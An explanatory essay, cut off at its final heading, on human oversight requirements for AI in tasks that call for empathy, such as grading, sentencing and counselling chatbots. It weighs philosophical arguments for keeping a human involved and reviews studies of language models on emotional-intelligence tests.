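# Human oversight requirements for AI in tasks that call for empathy and social judgement

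## What oversight requirements are, and which tasks call for empathy

Human oversight requirements are rules under which a human must perform, review or monitor a task in which an organisation uses AI, or be available to take it over. They appear in laws on AI such as the EU AI Act, in data protection law, and in the licensing rules of professions such as psychotherapy. Many of the tasks they cover depend on understanding another person well. Examples include grading a struggling pupil, dismissing a worker, sentencing an offender and talking to somebody in a crisis.

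A school might use an AI system to grade the essays of a fifteen-year-old pupil whose mother died in the autumn term and whose marks have since collapsed. The system gives her November essay a low mark. The mark may be right, since the essay is short and goes off topic, and a second marker who knew nothing about her might well have given it the same. The case raises the question of what the school needs a human for.

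On these facts, a human is not needed to correct an error. Someone has to notice that the drop in the student's mark is unlike her and find out the reason, which the essay will not show. Someone with the authority to set the mark aside has to decide whether it should count, and answer for setting it aside if another parent complains. Whatever they decide, somebody should probably talk to her. The school could automate parts of this. Software with access to her past marks would detect the drop sooner than a busy teacher, and if the school office had entered the death in her record, the software could also recommend an extension. Missing information about her circumstances is therefore a defect of one particular set-up, and not yet a reason to require a human.

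*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), an article on human oversight in EU law, discusses a similar case. A teacher sees a student consistently underperforming, talks to him, and learns that he has, for example, a learning disability or siblings to look after. The teacher can then offer later deadlines, another form of assessment or a route to counselling. The article gives three grounds on which human oversight might make AI decisions fairer: a human can catch bias and error, accept liability that a machine cannot, and bring empathy. For the bereaved pupil, there may be no bias or error to catch, and any official who signs off the marks could supply the liability. The case for oversight there depends mostly on empathy, so the term needs a clear definition.

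### Empathy and its neighbours

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of empathy. In *Empathy*, Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) collected 43 definitions and sorted the differences into eight themes, including whether empathy is thinking or feeling and whether it has to lead to action. For oversight rules, it helps to split empathy into three components. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy is sharing that feeling or being moved by it. Expressed empathy is showing this in a response, which for the teacher means her words, her tone and perhaps the extension itself.

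A person can be weaker in one component of empathy than in the other. Autistic people, as Cuff and colleagues summarise the research, often appear to have difficulty with the cognitive component and average levels of the affective one, while psychopathic individuals show the opposite pattern. Understanding someone's feelings can also help a person manipulate them, so a teacher or a system that reads the pupil's grief correctly does not necessarily act in her interest.

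The disputed component of empathy is its expression. Cuff and colleagues leave behaviour out of their definition because people can feel empathy without acting on it, for instance when acting would be dangerous. Writers closer to practice tend to include it. McQuellon's *Becoming “properly empathic”*, which is about conversation in cancer care, counts the ability to act in a way that conveys understanding as a separate component. *I feel your pain*, a review of organisational research on empathy from 1983 to 2018, lists behavioural empathy alongside cognitive and affective empathy. The wider definition suits oversight rules better, since a pupil has access only to what her teacher expresses.

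Corrêa and colleagues take it as obvious that AI has no emotions. If empathy must include an affective component, it follows that AI has no empathy, and no experiment could change that conclusion. Experiments can still test whether a system can work out what someone feels and reply appropriately, and a person can believe it can do both while holding that it feels nothing.

Sympathy is one of three ideas easily confused with empathy. It means feeling *for* someone rather than feeling *as* they do. An empathic teacher feels some of the pupil's sadness, while a sympathetic one feels concern. Several of the 43 definitions don't distinguish the two, but the difference may have practical effects. In a study that Cuff and colleagues describe, researchers gave doctors a written account of an upset patient and asked for either an empathic response ("I understand how you feel") or a sympathetic one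 ("I feel sorry for you"). The doctors who responded more sympathetically used more hospital resources.

Emotional intelligence is a broader term than empathy. It means skill in recognising, understanding and managing emotions, including one's own. A negotiator who stays calm when provoked shows emotional intelligence but may feel nothing for the other side.

Corrêa and colleagues contrast empathy with fairness, which they define as treating people equally under consistent standards and being accountable for it. A system that marks the bereaved pupil's essay exactly as it marks everyone else's is consistent, and to that extent fair. The article argues that empathy brings in context and so can lead to a fairer result. But empathy can also make a result less fair. Cuff and colleagues find that whether one person empathises with another depends partly on how similar the two are, how much the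 observer values the other person, the observer's mood, and how much else is on the observer's mind. A teacher may empathise with a likeable girl and give her an extension, but unfairly overlook a quiet boy in the same position.

### Decision tasks and care tasks

Social-emotional judgement means working out what another person feels and what their circumstances are, then choosing a response that fits. A social-emotional task is one that neither a person nor a machine could do well without this judgement. This definition leaves open whether a machine could do such a task well.

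Many consequential decisions about people, such as whether an applicant's income falls below a threshold, call for accuracy rather than empathy. Deciding what to do about an applicant who has no documents to prove hardship does call for empathy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where it says a system that assesses welfare claims should recognise such a case and alert a human. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, makes a similar distinction. It considers automated systems inadequate for some decisions, in the field of justice for example, that require someone to weigh ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences as well as estimate likelihoods.

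Social-emotional tasks come in two kinds. A decision task ends in a decision about a person, such as a grade, a dismissal, a criminal sentence, or the refusal of a benefit. In an example from Corrêa and colleagues, an employee misses deadlines after a personal loss. A manager might allow some flexibility, but a system that uses only performance metrics flags the employee and triggers penalties. A care task is meant to help or comfort someone. Therapy is the standard example, and others are answering a crisis line, talking with a cancer patient about a bad scan, and keeping a housebound person company.

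The distinction matters because a human can intervene at different points in the two kinds of task. A decision usually leaves a record and takes effect at a known moment, so a second person can check it beforehand and the person concerned can appeal afterwards. Empathy here is mostly a means to a good decision. If the pupil gets the right extension, it may matter little whether the person who granted it felt anything. In a care task, the exchange itself is the service. Nobody can take back a cold reply to a suicidal person, and a supervisor who reads the transcript the next morning is too late to prevent it. The helper's own feelings are also more likely to matter, because being cared about may be part of what the other person came for.

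Some jobs require both a decision and emotional support. A crisis counsellor comforts the caller and also decides whether to send an ambulance. The bereaved pupil needs a decision about her mark and someone to talk to, and she may already be talking to a chatbot. *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (KPRC Click2Houston, 2026) reports a *JAMA Pediatrics* study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used AI chatbots for mental health advice, and nearly two-thirds of those users had never told anyone. A school can put a teacher in charge of its own grading system but not of a conversation it doesn't know about, so any oversight requirement for such conversations would have to apply to the company that runs the chatbot.

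### Five forms of human involvement

Oversight requirements differ a good deal in what they oblige people to do. Suppose a company runs a counselling chatbot for adults with low mood, which reads what they type and answers within seconds. Five forms of requirement would change its business in different ways:

- Under *reservation*, only a human may perform the task. The company could not let the chatbot counsel anyone. It would have to employ counsellors, and might keep the software for booking appointments.
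- Under *review*, a human must approve the AI's output before it takes effect. A counsellor would read each draft reply and send it, change it or discard it, and the user would see nothing until then.
- Under *monitoring*, a human watches the system in use and can override or stop it. The company would assign an overseer to follow live conversations, with the means to break into one or to switch the chatbot off. Replies would still go out without approval.
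- Under *intervention on request*, the user can ask for a human to look at the case or take part in it. The company would have to tell users so and keep someone available to respond.
- Under *hand-off*, the system passes the user to a human when a set trigger occurs, such as talk of suicide. The company would have to define the trigger, build something that detects it, and make sure that a trained person is there to take over.

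Reservation and review put a human on every case. The number of counsellors then limits the number of users, and the chatbot loses most of its appeal, which was an instant answer at any hour. With monitoring, one overseer can cover many conversations but will miss things in some of them. Intervention on request and hand-off need fewer staff because most users never meet a human, but both depend on someone or something signalling that a human is needed. A person in despair may not ask for help, and a grieving fifteen-year-old may not use her right to have a teacher look again at her mark. Hand-off removes the need to ask but relies on detecting these cases. The EDPS warns that a system facing an unusual case may carry on, even when it registers high uncertainty, unless its builders gave it an explicit mechanism for deferring to a human.

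Legislators can combine the forms, for instance by requiring both monitoring and hand-off for the same chatbot. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends matching oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where a high risk to people's rights is likely and lighter ones elsewhere. This is sensible but hard to apply to the counselling chatbot, because the stakes may be modest for most users but extreme for a few whom the company cannot identify in advance.

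The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls this involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions and is more than a formality. As an example of failure, it cites the exams regulator Ofqual, which in 2020 used an algorithm to standardise grades for GCSEs and A-levels, the main English school examinations, based on schools' past performance. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

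Two common phrases roughly match two of these forms of oversight. In a list of key terms for AI agents, the Australian Government uses "human in the loop" for systems where a human reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, which is close to review. It uses "human on the loop" for systems that run autonomously while a human supervises and intervenes, which is monitoring. Neither phrase fits the other three forms well. Reservation keeps AI out of the task altogether. With intervention on request or hand-off, the chatbot runs with no human involved until a user or a trigger brings one in.

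Many writers also use "human in the loop" more loosely. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term to any AI system that operates with human feedback or intervention. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute use it for oversight, intervention and collaboration alike. If a company advertises a counselling chatbot "with a human in the loop", users can't tell whether a counsellor approves every message or staff only correct some of its errors.

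### AI already does this work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fluent, warm replies to people who describe their troubles. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice. About half of those surveyed used chatbots at all, so the share among users is roughly one in five. Surveys that count only users, or that word the question more broadly, produce larger numbers. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a figure of 31% among regular users in the UK, but its question also covered help with decisions.

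If a chatbot can find words for the bereaved pupil about as good as her teacher's, a rule that still requires the teacher needs a reason other than the chatbot's inability to do the task. People's preferences might be part of that reason. In the experiments of *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), participants consistently chose a human over AI when they wanted emotional engagement. That preference is a reason to make sure a human is available, but forbidding the chatbot to someone who would rather use it at two in the morning requires a stronger argument.

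## The reasons for requiring a human, and the objections to them

European data protection law and American criminal law have both moved towards a right to a human decision, but Huq observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no jurisdiction had defined that right precisely. The difficulty is partly that people want a human for different reasons, and a rule that satisfies one reason can do nothing for another. Some reasons concern the quality of the result and weaken as AI improves, while others would hold even if a machine did the job perfectly.

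### Deciding about a person

People who object to an algorithm deciding a benefit claim or a criminal sentence often think that each case deserves to be judged on its own merits. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgement can serve it. Roughly, the argument is that justice sometimes requires a decision-maker to look at a case without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. On this view, an algorithm can't do that because it can only generalise, either from rules written in advance or from patterns in past data. A marking system compares the bereaved pupil's essay with thousands of others, and on that comparison the low mark is right. A defender of individual justice would say that comparing essays is the wrong way to decide what to do about her.

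The obvious objection is that humans generalise too. A judge with twenty years on the bench sees a new defendant partly through the last few hundred. Defenders of the requirement can reply that a person is able to notice a fact nobody anticipated, see that it matters, and put the usual pattern aside. This is a good reply against a scoring system with a dozen fixed inputs, because a bereavement can't change the score if it isn't one of them. The reply is weaker against a language model, which can read a page of free text about the pupil's autumn and respond to things nobody listed beforehand. Defenders can still claim that even a well-informed machine would treat her as an instance of a type, but it is hard to say exactly what a human does instead.

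Binns also sees a conflict between individual justice and the principles of consistency and non-discrimination, which both depend on comparing cases. A teacher who looks only at the pupil in front of her can't know whether she is being fair to the rest of the class. And if an organisation applies human judgement to only some cases, it provides individual justice unequally. If everyone deserves individual justice, the argument supports having every case reviewed by someone who examines the case as well as the score. Intervention on request would mostly benefit people who know how to ask, and in a school those are likely to be the children of confident parents.

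Corrêa and colleagues see a more modest role for the human. They link oversight to fairness in three ways, each involving a different sense of "fair". Correcting bias serves non-discrimination, having a liable person serves accountability, and empathy serves what they call substantive fairness, which takes a person's circumstances into account. Their example for bias is software that searches airline passenger records for possible criminals. It produces only probabilities, so police officers review its results, and the European Commission hopes that the officers will counteract its bias. Correcting bias is a good reason for oversight only if overseers actually catch errors.

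One argument for requiring empathy is that it helps the decision-maker learn relevant facts. A fair decision often depends on things about a person's life that are missing from the record, and people tend to reveal such things to someone who asks and seems to understand. So someone capable of empathy should talk to the person before deciding. The teacher in the example may well feel for the student who has siblings to look after, but she changes her decision because of what she learns by asking.

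A machine might be better than a human at getting people to confide. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, cite research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents than to other people because they worried less about being judged. A boy who is ashamed of his home life may tell a chatbot what he would never tell his teacher. But the finding may not hold when what people disclose is used to make decisions about them. People probably feel safe with a virtual agent partly because what they tell it has no consequences. If the boy knows that the chatbot reports to whoever sets his mark, he may be just as guarded with it as with his teacher. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it.

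If the argument succeeds, it supports review by someone who makes inquiries first, which is more than many organisations mean by review. Corrêa and colleagues stress that an overseer without enough time cannot look into context. They also warn that explanations of a system's output can backfire, because people tend to take an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't engage with its content. One remedy they mention is for overseers to make an independent check before seeing the output. Without that check, a teacher who has already read that the essay is short and off topic might well inquire no further.

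#### Role-reversibility

The arguments from individual justice and from fact-finding would both be weaker if machines became good at finding and weighing the facts of people's lives. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) offer an argument that doesn't depend on machines being bad at this. They argue that whoever judges should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day face a jury herself, so she has reason to think "there but for the grace of God", and her verdict is part of a community governing itself.

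The argument is that, in a democracy, only those who are vulnerable to a process of judgement and its effects should carry it out. A machine cannot go to prison, so it should not judge defendants, however accurate it is. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model. They accept that role-reversibility was not, in any strong sense, the historical reason for having juries, but they count it among the best reasons for keeping them. They suggest, half-jokingly, that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants. A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), describes role-reversibility as a deontic reason, meaning that it does not depend on results and would hold even if machines did better than people by every utilitarian measure.

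This goes against a strong trend in legal scholarship. In the online law journal Jotwell, a review of the 2019 article notes that many scholars have come to treat automation and standardisation as an ideal for the law. The most direct answer is *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023), which argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. The ideal may be necessary for reaching those ends with human judges, but society might reach them in some other way with AI judges. Suppose one of the ends is restraint, since a judge who could be put on trial has a reason not to be cruel. Legislators who could be put on trial themselves might write the same restraint into the limits on an AI judge.

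Existing courts raise another doubt. A well-paid judge is unlikely ever to be charged with benefit fraud, yet few people would say that she shouldn't hear such a case. If the judge and defendant must have a realistic chance of trading places, many human judges don't meet the requirement, and if a bare possibility is enough, it isn't clear how much the requirement matters.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez reply that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, explains that justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. Machines might therefore help to make outcomes more just and still leave mercy out. The summary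 is more cautious than the article, saying only that mercy will be "far harder to automate". Suppose a court programmed its software to shorten one sentence in fifty at random. Hardly anyone would call this mercy, even if it looked like mercy in the statistics, because nobody would have considered the offender and decided to be lenient.

Mercy can be unfair. A judge who spares one defendant for no reason that applies to others has treated the others more harshly, and if she spares those she finds sympathetic, her choices may reflect prejudice. Still, role-reversibility seems the best-developed argument for reserving decision tasks for humans. Under this argument, it would not be enough for a judge to approve a machine's sentence, because the machine would have done the judging. The argument is strongest for criminal punishment. It fits dismissal fairly well, because managers can lose their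 jobs too. It fits school marks poorly, because a teacher once sat school exams but won't sit them again.

#### Answerability

A person wronged by a decision should be able to get an explanation and redress from whoever is responsible. An AI system can't pay compensation and isn't deterred by penalties, so a human has to answer for what it does. Corrêa and colleagues make this argument about accountability, tying liability to repairing harm and deterring it. In their example, a doctor who reviews and confirms an AI system's diagnosis can be held to account if the treatment harms the patient.

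However, a hospital can pay compensation without any doctor having signed anything. Corrêa and colleagues themselves allow the liable party to be a legal entity, such as a company. The argument therefore shows that somebody must answer for the system as a whole, but requiring a human to be involved in each decision needs a further argument.

That further step can do harm. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Corrêa and colleagues draw on her work to give two reasons why an overseer may have little control. Operators' skills decline when automation takes over the routine work, and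 people are bad at taking charge suddenly when something unexpected happens. A counsellor who monitors forty chatbot conversations and misses the one that goes wrong is formally answerable, but it would be more honest to blame whoever decided that one person could monitor that many.

The argument still holds despite Elish's worry, but only if responsibility goes with control. A teacher can answer for a mark if she had the power to change it, had time to look at it, and understands it well enough to explain it to the pupil. The school should answer for everything else, including how it set up her job. On those terms, answerability supports review by a named person. Monitoring could also satisfy it, provided that the organisation is liable for what an attentive overseer would still miss.

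### Caring for a person

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. People confided in it, which disturbed him. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give some tasks to computers even if computers can do them. These included any work that depends on respect, understanding and love between people, such as the work of judges and psychiatrists.

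Weizenbaum argues that some work consists in one person's respect and understanding for another, which a computer cannot give, whatever words it prints. Giving such work to a computer therefore removes what made it valuable, even if clients report feeling better. But who is wronged if the client knows that it is a program, prefers it and does feel better? Weizenbaum's side has to answer that the client has lost something without noticing, which is an uncomfortable claim to make to an adult about their own therapy. The argument supports reserving such work for humans, and it covers more tasks than any of the other arguments. It also assumes that a human would otherwise do the work, but therapists are scarce and the client may otherwise have nobody.

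*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) narrows the claim to medicine and nursing, and argues that the obstacle to empathy is one of principle. Much of the literature on AI in these fields instead discusses technical obstacles, which engineers might remove. According to the Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), the thesis is that simulating empathy with AI is impossible, because AI cannot experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve human empathy.

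The claim that AI cannot empathise depends on how empathy is defined. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, the protocol for a review of research, objects that requiring AI to feel sets a higher standard than health care usually applies. The field tends to define empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and AI could plausibly do both. Montemayor and colleagues might reply that this definition was good enough for hospitals as long as all their staff were human and could be presumed to feel something.

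The moral claim holds even if empathy is defined differently, but it also counts against some human doctors, which its supporters may not expect. If a distressed patient deserves someone who feels for her, then an exhausted doctor who no longer feels anything is failing her too. University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* reports that at least a third of GPs worldwide say they are burned out, and more than 60% in some specialties. If taken seriously, the argument has implications for how hospitals staff their wards as well as for which machines they keep out of them.

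*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that different medical uses of AI call for different empathic capacities, and that some patients need to feel that someone truly cares about them. A reminder to take tablets needs very little empathy. *Why care resists coding* accepts AI that supports a clinician who remains answerable for interpreting results and talking to the patient, and objects mainly to AI that takes over part of the relationship. It describes care as a practice grounded in mutual vulnerability, which is close to what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask of judges. On this view, a nurse could use AI to prepare for a conversation about a bad scan but should have the conversation herself, so only part of the job is reserved for humans. The underlying concern is common but not universal, raised as a lack of empathy or humanness in 29 of the 101 articles reviewed in *Exploring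 the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*. One psychiatrist in the studies it covers expected to feel lonely if they sought help and were offered a robot.

#### What empathy costs

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that it matters to a patient whether a helper feels anything, even if the words are the same. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, develops the argument. On her account, empathy takes time, thought and emotional effort, which people have in limited amounts, so they ration it and give it mostly to those close to them. Someone who receives it therefore learns that they matter. An AI system gives up nothing to reply and would respond with the same enthusiasm to anyone else, so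 the recipient cannot learn from its reply that they matter. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) restates the point in terms of expectations: genuine empathy leads the recipient to expect closeness and commitment in future, and it does this less well when it becomes effortless, automated or outsourced.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants imagined distressing scenes, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. For each scene, they chose whether to receive a reply from a human or from an AI. They preferred human replies, as Perry would predict, but they rated the AI replies they received as showing more effort, which Perry says AI cannot offer.

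This is a problem for Perry's argument, but it doesn't refute it. In the first study, research assistants wrote the human replies in advance for an imaginary person. Neither they nor ChatGPT had chosen to respond to that participant in particular, and neither would be there for the participant later. The study therefore left out most of what Perry says makes human empathy valuable.

Professionals are a bigger problem for her argument. A crisis worker takes whichever call comes next and would be just as kind to any other caller. As Rubin and colleagues would point out, the worker does spend limited reserves on the caller, but this shows the caller that the worker is committed to the job, not that the caller is special to the worker. Because empathy is draining, people also hold it back. Healthcare professionals sometimes do so to avoid burnout, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive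 AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, and so empathy is in short supply where people need it most.

Rubin and colleagues place patients on two scales, how much they want practical tools and how much they want human connection. They expect AI to be useful for the tools but poor at the connection, and they don't ask for it to be kept out of therapy altogether. Evidence from online therapy partly fits this. In one programme supported by a therapist, patients' relationship with the programme predicted whether their symptoms eased, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they stuck with it. The scales are hard to apply because patients can misjudge what they need, and their needs change during therapy. Helplines are a clearer case. People call them mainly to have someone to talk to, and Rubin and colleagues fear that a service with only a bot could make repeat callers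 worse. They describe their proposal as mostly theoretical. If it is right, it supports intervention on request, so that anyone who wants a human can have one, and hand-off for users in crisis, but not a ban on chatbots teaching breathing exercises.

The sociologist Allison Pugh looks at the same exchange from the worker's side. In *The Last Human Job* (2024), which draws on interviews with therapists, doctors, teachers, chaplains and others, she calls the work of seeing another person and letting them know they have been seen "connective labor". She argues that this recognition gives people dignity and purpose, and that because it happens between two humans, automating the work would destroy what it produces. One objection is that people in experiments report feeling heard by AI. A defender of Pugh's view could reply that feeling seen is different from being seen, though someone who feels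 seen may not care about the difference.

Pugh also argues that scripts, checklists and targets have already made much of this work mechanical, which makes a machine look like a reasonable replacement. The University of Leicester's article makes the same criticism of medicine, where doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records and must follow set protocols. The value of connective labour is a reason to reserve this work for humans, but doing so would be pointless if they had no time to connect with people. Human review of AI output has the same problem, since a counsellor who approves two hundred draft replies in a shift does not connect with any of the people receiving them.

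### The case against relying on human empathy

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy is a poor guide to what is right. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person, usually someone close by or similar to the observer, and neglects everybody else. It also does not increase in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. In a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants who were encouraged to empathise with a sick child were more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children in greater need. Bloom prefers what he calls rational compassion, concern for people's welfare combined with reasoning about how best to help.

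This is a serious challenge for decision tasks, because a fair decision gives equal weight to people in equal need, and empathy gives some of them extra weight for bad reasons. A rule that requires a human for the sake of empathy could therefore make decisions less fair, as with the quiet boy whom the teacher overlooks, who would have been better off with the machine.

Inzlicht, Bloom and two colleagues, who had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing, extend the case to care. They put aside whether AI can really have empathy and ask how expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. They argue that people benefit from feeling understood and cared for, but that humans provide this unreliably. Humans tend to avoid empathising with strangers, they tire, they favour their own group, and they bend rules for those they feel for. AI can express empathy without these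 failings, so it could relieve suffering that human empathy does not reach. People can feel cared for by a chatbot, just as they can become attached to a television character they know is fictional. According to a study the article cites, people feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

The argument's weak point is its evidence that AI lacks the human failings, which comes from the four researchers' own trials of ChatGPT, with prompts modelled on classic empathy experiments. One chatbot's even-handedness in a few conversations gives little support to a claim about AI in general. The researchers are franker about the risks than most advocates. They call it manipulative to hide from users that the sympathy comes from a machine. Someone who gets used to sympathy that never runs out may find the limited sympathy of other people disappointing and end up lonelier.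 People might also leave the work of caring to AI and get worse at it, much as drivers who rely on GPS may lose the ability to find their own way. A company could use the bond to influence its customers, and a system that validates everything may encourage a man who wants to exploit his partner. The researchers write that empathy needs moral discernment to be constructive, and they leave open whether AI is capable of it.

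None of those risks clearly calls for reserving these tasks for humans. Disclosure would deal with the deception, and monitoring might catch a chatbot that encourages cruelty. The loss of people's own capacity to care is harder to address, because an overseer watching individual conversations would not notice it. In a later essay, *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron describe themselves as cautious optimists. In a separate chapter, Wenger, Cameron and Orlandi decline to rank human and AI empathy and instead set out what each offers in particular situations. That approach fits best with letting the recipient choose.

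Perry and Inzlicht's group both think that AI offers the same warmth to everyone and never runs out of it. Inzlicht's group thinks this makes the warmth impartial, while Perry thinks it makes it empty. Which of them is right probably depends on the task. Someone claiming a benefit should not want an official who cares more about her than about the next claimant, but someone whose mother has just died may want that kind of care from a friend. Crisis lines fall awkwardly between these cases because they should treat all callers alike, yet every caller wants to matter.

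### Does empathy as inquiry answer Bloom?

Corrêa and colleagues' account of empathy as a way of finding facts may avoid Bloom's objection, which is only to shared feeling. The teacher who asks a student why his marks have dropped is using cognitive and expressed empathy to learn a fact, and once she has learned it, the decision need not depend on her feelings. Other people can check whether the student looks after his siblings, and the school can apply one policy on extensions to every pupil in that position, whether or not anyone feels for them. Bloom's rational compassion would seem to require all of this.

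Partiality still affects the choice of whom to ask, though. A teacher who feels for the likeable girl will have the conversation with her, and may put the boy's marks down to laziness. She may also be more ready to believe the girl. A school can reduce the first problem by removing the choice, for instance with a rule that any pupil whose marks fall by a set amount gets a conversation. Software would be good at applying such a rule. With that addition, inquiry answers most of Bloom's objection for decisions about marks, dismissals and benefits, and it makes sense for software to identify the cases and a human to ask the questions.

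But the answer weakens the case for a human. If empathy matters only for the facts it brings in, a machine that asked better questions and got truer answers would do just as well, and the case for a human would depend entirely on how people respond to the machine. Inquiry also doesn't account for mercy, which by definition the facts don't entitle a person to. In care tasks, it misses Perry and Pugh's point. A therapist who drew out a patient's history skilfully but felt nothing would have completed the inquiry, and the patient might reasonably want something more.

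### What a signature is worth

Suppose the school adopts the least demanding rule, under which software marks the essays and a teacher signs the list. That may satisfy answerability, if the teacher could have refused to sign and can explain the bereaved pupil's mark to the father. Otherwise, she is there to take the blame. Her signature doesn't give the pupil individual justice, because nobody has looked at the pupil's case, and it brings in no new facts, because nobody has asked the pupil anything. For those two purposes, the teacher needs time and has to talk to the pupil.

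Having a judge sign a sentence chosen by a machine does not satisfy role-reversibility. The judge could one day be a defendant herself, but she has not done the judging, and if the sentence is harsh she has passed up the chance to show mercy. Only reservation, which leaves the judging to a human, satisfies it. Weizenbaum, Montemayor and colleagues, and Pugh also need reservation, at least for the part of the work in which one person attends to another. Reservation is harder to defend there, because a rule that keeps machines out of care also binds people who would rather talk to one.

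Perry's argument does not require the human to oversee the AI. On Perry's account, a teacher who never saw the mark but gave up her lunch break to sit with the pupil would have done more than one who checked every essay in the year.

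## How well AI performs in tasks that call for empathy

Some of the reasons for requiring a human hold only if AI does the work badly. Researchers have tested how well it does, using methods that range in realism from multiple-choice questions about feelings to trials in which people with a diagnosis use a chatbot for weeks. Many of the results are for models from 2023 to 2025, which are old for this field, so each score below comes with its date.

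### Tests of emotional understanding

Psychologists use tests of emotional intelligence that have right and wrong answers. In one item, a colleague tells you in tears that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. You choose among five responses, which include listening until he calms down, telling him the meeting can't wait, and cancelling the meeting to start the handover at once.

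Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six language models in December 2024 and January 2025. The models, which included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, took each test ten times. They averaged 81% correct. The human average was 56%, which comes from the groups of 112 to 200 people, many of them students, on whom the tests' developers had first tried them out. The gap was large on every test, between 1.1 and 4.1 standard deviations. (Researchers call this measure Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

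The models may have seen some of the items in training, since three of the tests are available in full online. But memorization is unlikely to explain all of their performance, because they also scored 86% on a test whose items are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which 467 people found about as hard overall as the originals.

A multiple-choice test leaves out most of what the bereaved pupil's teacher has to do. The test describes the situation in a few sentences, states that there is an emotion to deal with, and includes the right answer among the options. The teacher has to suspect from a short, off-topic essay that something is wrong, think of something to say, and think again when the girl shrugs. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are often ambiguous, and that their tests, which come from Australia and Switzerland, may not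 suit other cultures. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) adds that one of the five tests, in which the test-taker mostly names an emotion, does not assess whether the action that follows would help or harm.

Newer models did much worse on a harder test. For *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 items in English and Chinese and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some items test whether a model can identify an emotion the speaker is hiding. In one, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without saying how to improve it, and the junior asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior was hurt, but the correct answer was that he was annoyed. No model got more than 39% of the hidden-emotion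 items right in English, or more than 58% in Chinese.

Lv and colleagues also compared the models' replies in open conversation, two at a time. GPT-5 was among the best at the test questions, but it came eighth of nine in English conversation and last in Chinese. One user said she had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband came late and without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed ways to talk to him. The reply from Doubao, a Chinese model with a middling test score, stated what she had only implied, that he could remember a colleague's occasion but not her most important day.

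These rankings compare the nine models only with each other, so they don't show how any of them would compare with a good human listener. They do suggest that in AI, as in people, strong cognitive empathy doesn't guarantee strong expressed empathy. A multiple-choice test would therefore be a poor basis for licensing counselling chatbots, because it doesn't measure how well they express empathy.

### Ratings of written replies

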